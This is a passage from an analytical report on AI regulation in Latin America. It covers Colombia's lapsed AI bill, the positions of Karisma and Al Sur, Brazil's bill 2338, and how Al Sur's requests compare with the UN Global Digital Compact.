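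Besides its rules on subsidies, the bill would have banned real-time facial recognition in public spaces unless a judge authorised it for an urgent case, such as finding a missing person. The ban was stricter than any specific rule Colombia had for police cameras, but weaker than the complete moratorium Botero supported in 2022.

In December 2025 two members of Congress recommended the bill for its first debate, in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate* (2025). They removed the description of AI as a "discipline" but kept the Ministry of Science as the authority. The debate never took place, and the bill lapsed on 19 June 2026 when it ran out of time.

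A technology trade association had asked Congress to drop the bill, according to Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*. The association argued that 91.8% of Colombian companies were small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those used AI. That may be a reason to spare small companies some paperwork, but not to leave government systems without rules, so it supports Karisma's case for treating the state and companies separately.

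Congress now has to start again. Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer at Garrigues, says in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) that a new bill, number 025 of 2026, repeats much of the old text. Villegas Carrasquilla expects the government of President Abelardo de la Espriella not to support it in its current form. Revista Raya counted at least three new general proposals within a month of the old bill's failure, while Lozano mentioned two in October. Colombia is unlikely to have a framework law soon.

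At least one other proposal is narrower. *Armonización de la inteligencia artificial para el trabajo* (2026), a bill drafted by the right-wing party Centro Democrático, deals only with AI and work. Work is also on Karisma's list, but that does not mean Karisma supports the bill.

There is no clear public record of Karisma's position on the government's bill 043. The House committee invited Karisma's co-director, Juan Diego Castañeda, to the 2024 hearing on the earlier bill, but the invitation does not show that he spoke. Judging by its 2023 arguments, Karisma would probably have objected to bill 043's breadth and European model but welcomed some of its controls on state systems.

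The working group's March 2026 comments do not establish what Karisma wants from an AI law. They name five contributing organisations, and Karisma is not one of them. The group kept most speakers anonymous, so someone from Karisma may have attended, but that would not make the comments Karisma's position.

The group shows how Karisma's proposed forum might work. Since October 2023 it has held twelve sessions with more than 500 people from government, business, universities, unions and civil society. But participants still disagreed about how to define AI, and nobody signed up for the session on definitions. The group's written comments reached Congress almost four months after the committee report. Karisma's forum could improve a bill only if legislators waited for its advice, and Colombia's legislators have had little reason to do so.

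## What do Karisma and Al Sur ask of AI rules elsewhere in the region and at the United Nations?

Al Sur wants AI rules to start from human rights and each country's existing problems. It judged Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Colombia by this standard in four case studies, published together as *Caminos regulatorios para la IA en América Latina* (Regulatory Paths for AI in Latin America). It had already made more detailed requests to the United Nations in 2023, with Karisma among the eleven signatories.

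### Al Sur's criticism of four countries

Observacom's *A comprehensive analysis by AlSur examines Latin America’s AI regulation efforts*, the main account of the case studies, credits the consortium as a whole and gives neither authors nor a date. Al Sur probably finished the work in 2024 or 2025, because it includes a count of Brazilian bills for 2023 and its criticism of Peru would make little sense after that country adopted detailed AI rules in 2025.

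Karisma very likely contributed to the Colombian case. Al Sur complains there that Colombia's ethical frameworks for AI are not connected to its data protection and copyright laws, and Karisma had told Congress much the same in December 2023. There is less reason to credit Karisma with the findings on the other three countries.

In Brazil, Al Sur objects to laws written in response to scandals. University students had reportedly made deepfakes, realistic fake nude images, of fellow students. Legislators introduced at least 25 bills on the issue in 2023. Al Sur expects more bills like these until Brazil passes a comprehensive law. It also thinks foreign legislation has led Brazil to fit its rules to "techno-solutionist projects", which treat technology as the answer to social problems, and to neglect its own population's needs.

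Twenty-five bills on one problem is clearly wasteful, but a specific rule on deepfakes may still be useful. Someone whose classmates circulate a fake nude image of them needs a remedy soon, and one good amendment to the law on sexual images could provide it.

Al Sur complains that a general AI proposal in Mexico copies the EU's risk-based model, concentrates on risks that do not yet exist and draws attention away from mass biometric surveillance in the name of national security. Observacom calls the proposal a regulation, but it was probably a bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America* compares proposals in six countries, including Mexico, and treats only Peru's as already approved.

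The EU's AI Act restricts real-time facial recognition by police in public spaces but exempts systems used only for national security. If Mexico copied that exemption, authorities could avoid the restrictions by citing national security, the justification that worries Al Sur. To prevent this, a Mexican law would need to define national security narrowly or cover those systems explicitly.

Al Sur found that Peru had created several institutions to promote the ethical use of technology but had not analysed the risks of AI or decided how to deal with them. Peru's later regulation partly addresses this gap, but with a simplified version of the EU approach that Al Sur criticised in Mexico. The two criticisms are compatible if Al Sur objects to importing a list of risks without studying local ones, but they give legislators little idea of what kind of risk-based law Al Sur would accept.

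Al Sur also says that effective participation by civil society in making AI rules has been "null" in Mexico, Peru and Colombia. For Colombia this is too strong if it means that nobody was consulted, because Karisma attended a government workshop on AI policy in 2024 and Congress held public hearings. The claim is more convincing if it is about the effect of participation. *De la Red a los algoritmos*, a study of AI governance in the region, says that civil society's participation is limited and that governments and companies dominate. It also criticises consultations in which people can't trace what happened to their comments. Publishing a response to each main proposal would be an easy way to fix that, and it would show whether participation had any effect.

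### Brazil's bill 2338

Brazil has come closer than Colombia or Mexico to passing a comprehensive AI law. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced bill 2338 in May 2023, based on a draft by a commission of jurists. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. According to El Cronista, the bill's main elements are risk classes, transparency requirements and rules on civil liability, which determine who pays when a system causes harm.

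The Senate's version bans some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Its high-risk category includes systems that help decide who receives essential public services, so it would probably cover a Brazilian equivalent of Sisbén. High-risk systems need an algorithmic impact assessment, and the people they affect can ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. A family that loses a benefit because of a mistake needs these kinds of protection. Brazil's data protection authority would coordinate supervision, which looks better than Colombia's plan to have a ministry that promotes AI also regulate it.

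The bill is weaker on facial recognition. It bans real-time identification in public spaces except for purposes such as finding missing people and carrying out arrest warrants. A system like the one in Buenos Aires, which led to mistaken detentions, could therefore be legal in Brazil.

Copyright is another point of dispute in Brazil's AI bill, which would make AI developers pay rights holders, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). The Senate's version also lets research institutions, libraries and museums run automated analysis of protected material for research, which is close to the exception Karisma wanted in Colombia. One law could settle both payment and research use, but including copyright also gives media companies and AI developers a reason to fight over a bill meant to protect people from harmful automated decisions.

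The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the Chamber's version, had not finished his report, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

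Bitencourt (2026), in *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições*, attributes the delay to a quarrel between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, after the Senate rejected Lula's nominee for the Supreme Court. Motta saw no point in hurrying the bill while the two men were quarreling. Lula and Alcolumbre reconciled shortly before the elections, and a person close to the government expected the bill to move again.

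Bill 2338 was still in the Chamber in early November. The deputies have finished voting on a separate bill about competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*), but they do not appear to have voted on bill 2338. If they change the Senate's text, the Senate will have to consider the bill again.

By October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to bill 2338 for joint consideration, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Congress also had separate bills on using AI to monitor people who attack women and on governing AI in the public sector. The public sector bill is closer in form to what Karisma recommended for Colombia, where it wanted different rules for the state and for companies. But that advice concerned Colombian law and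 a much less developed bill, so it doesn't show that Karisma would choose the public sector bill for Brazil.

### Does Al Sur contradict Karisma?

Al Sur describes all four countries as cases of "legislative reactivity without a comprehensive legal framework". Karisma advised Colombia against a single AI law and asked for rules on four urgent subjects. A reader could reasonably conclude that Al Sur wants the kind of law Karisma opposes.

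A comprehensive legal framework could be a set of laws on data protection, copyright, public purchasing and police powers rather than a single statute, provided they fit together and leave no serious gaps. In its Colombian findings, Al Sur faults the country for ignoring laws it already has, which supports this reading. Karisma's specific rules would then be parts of the framework.

The two also object to different things. The Brazilian deepfake bills followed a scandal, and many of them must have overlapped. Karisma chose to address government scoring, police surveillance and automated management because they were already affecting people. It also objected to copying foreign models and focusing on speculative dangers, which are Al Sur's main complaints about Mexico.

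Karisma and Al Sur still partly disagree. In Brazil, Al Sur seems to expect a comprehensive law to be the solution and to see the specific bills as a symptom of not having one. Karisma would write specific rules first and return to a general law later, if at all. A Brazilian member of Al Sur could easily prefer the opposite order, because Brazil's Congress has a mature bill with a proposed regulator, while Colombia's had a vague definition of AI and little agreement.

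Al Sur's members probably agree on what good rules should do but recommend different approaches in different countries. But the phrase "comprehensive legal framework" leaves unclear which protections belong in a general law and which need their own. That choice matters to legislators, and Al Sur's advice would be clearer if it specified.

### Copying Europe and enforcing the rules

In *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the International Bar Association, Deslandes (2026) writes that many Latin American countries face a choice of following the EU, the United States or neither. Al Sur's criticisms point towards following neither. But Digital Watch reports in *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* that legal experts interviewed by the association thought the European model suited parts of the region's existing approach, especially in data protection and cybersecurity.

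Borrowing from European rules has practical advantages. Legislators can start from definitions and duties that others have debated for years. Companies that sell in both regions can reuse much of their compliance work, and a Latin American agency can ask for technical documents that suppliers already have to prepare for Europe. This could help with facial recognition, because governments in Al Sur's first survey had bought systems from French and Spanish companies. A copied duty can also be better than none. Peru's first AI statute had no concrete obligations, and the risk-based regulation that followed added some.

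None of this resolves Al Sur's complaint that foreign models overlook local problems, but a country can borrow selectively. It could adopt European rules on documentation and human review, then write its own list of dangerous uses after studying how its government and companies use AI. Colombia's list might include household scoring, and Mexico's would need to cover surveillance by security agencies.

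Enforcement is a more serious problem, because the EU model needs regulators who can decide whether a system is high-risk, understand the supplier's documents and investigate when something goes wrong. In its 2023 submission, Al Sur told the UN that data protection laws were often the main defence against abuses of AI, but that in most countries they were not mature enough for such complex systems. It asked for independent data protection authorities with the money, staff and technical knowledge to inspect and punish companies and public bodies. Even a supervisor named in law may not act, as Karisma found in Colombia, where the Procuraduría had never used its data protection powers over public bodies.

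Most of the AI instruments in the Universidad de los Andes' regional database date from 2023 or later, so institutions have had little time to prepare for them. Another European-style law may create duties without anyone checking compliance.

This objection applies equally to specific rules and to Al Sur's own requests for assessments and outside monitoring. It supports starting with a small number of government systems that can take away people's freedom or income. For new systems, an agency's contract could require the supplier to cooperate with auditors and let the agency withhold payment if the supplier refuses. That would take some expertise, but much less than supervising AI across the whole economy.

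### What Al Sur asked for in the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact gave Al Sur a chance to seek common standards for all these countries. Al Sur wanted governments to assess an AI system's effects on human rights before developing, buying or using it. The assessment would cover economic, social, cultural and environmental rights as well as privacy, and whether the system could worsen existing inequality.

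One of its examples is Horus, a system for predicting teenage pregnancy and school dropout that had been introduced in Argentina and was spreading to other countries, including Brazil. Such a system might pass an assessment limited to data security if nobody could steal the girls' records. Al Sur's broader assessment would also have to cover how officials would treat a girl once the software had labelled her likely to become pregnant, and whether other help would work better.

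Al Sur asked for people to have a say in a system from its design and purchase through its evaluation. It wanted special efforts to include marginalised groups, with offline consultation for those without good internet access. Offline consultation matters for welfare software because the people it scores may be the least able to comment on a website.

It also asked for regular monitoring, with outside evaluators involved at different stages who could find errors the designers had not anticipated. It wanted public information on the data a system uses, how its developers built it, who is involved, and any risks or abuses found. The authorities should also explain how they will repair any damage and why they are continuing or ending the project. Al Sur wanted UN bodies to follow the same standards when they develop, buy or finance AI.

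Such checks might have caught the missing photographs in Bogotá and the errors in the Buenos Aires list of wanted people. But Al Sur did not explain who should choose and pay the evaluators, or what should happen if a government wants to go ahead despite a negative assessment.

Al Sur was more definite about surveillance, asking that national rules require a moratorium on technologies that do not meet basic human rights criteria, including hacking tools, malware, drones and biometric systems. It also wanted judges to authorise intrusions on privacy in advance, and oversight bodies to have full access to the information, premises and equipment they need. It noted that authorities in Paraguay had spent a fund for expanding internet access on facial recognition cameras in the capital. Checks before purchase might have caught both this misuse of the money and the danger to privacy.

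Governments could use a technology once it met the criteria, so the moratorium's strength depends largely on who applies them. If the police can certify their own cameras, the moratorium may never take effect.

UN member states adopted the Compact in September 2024. The table compares the final text with Al Sur's requests.

| Al Sur's request in 2023 | The Compact adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessments before AI is developed, bought or used | Safeguards that include human rights due diligence, with no specific duty to assess a system before purchase |
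| Participation throughout the life of each system | Meaningful participation by all stakeholders in AI governance generally |
| Regular monitoring with outside evaluators | Effective oversight and remedies, and human oversight of AI, with no schedule of outside evaluations |
| Published information on data, actors, risks and repairs | A general commitment to promote transparency and accountability |
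| A moratorium on surveillance tools that fail human rights criteria | Surveillance laws that comply with international law, with no moratorium |

The Compact includes most of Al Sur's principles but leaves out nearly all the details that would force governments to act differently. It also endorses a risk-based approach to AI governance, without requiring countries to copy the EU's version. Because the Compact is non-binding soft law, it cannot compel a ministry to publish an assessment or switch off a camera.

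The similarities are poor evidence that Al Sur influenced the text. Human rights due diligence, transparency and participation were already common UN language, and many other groups asked for them. Al Sur itself cited a 2021 report by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, to support its requests on AI. It also cited UN calls for a moratorium on surveillance systems that fail basic criteria, but the moratorium did not get into the Compact.

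Al Sur also wanted future agreements to build on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states had approved. The consortium thought the recommendation could help countries write rules suited to their own circumstances. By Al Sur's argument, this would be only a start, because it wanted binding regulation that could force public bodies and companies to correct abuses.

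### Later work in international forums

Individual members have continued this work in their own names. In March 2026 Derechos Digitales (2026) sent evidence on AI and human rights to a consultation in the Inter-American human rights system. It said governments were quickly adopting AI in the name of efficiency in areas such as health, justice, child protection and welfare, and drew on case studies it had begun in 2019. The submission closely fits Al Sur's concerns, but it does not bind the other ten members.

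Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales also co-moderated a session on local alternatives in AI at a regional internet governance meeting in Córdoba, Argentina, in November 2025, according to LACIGF's *Inteligencia artificial local y contextual, alternativas para economías digitales sostenibles* (2025). The panel included Chile's foreign ministry and a Colombian technology trade association. A panel like this is useful for testing Al Sur's proposals on the officials who would have to apply them and the companies that would have to comply, although moderating a discussion does not commit Derechos Digitales or Al Sur to its conclusions.
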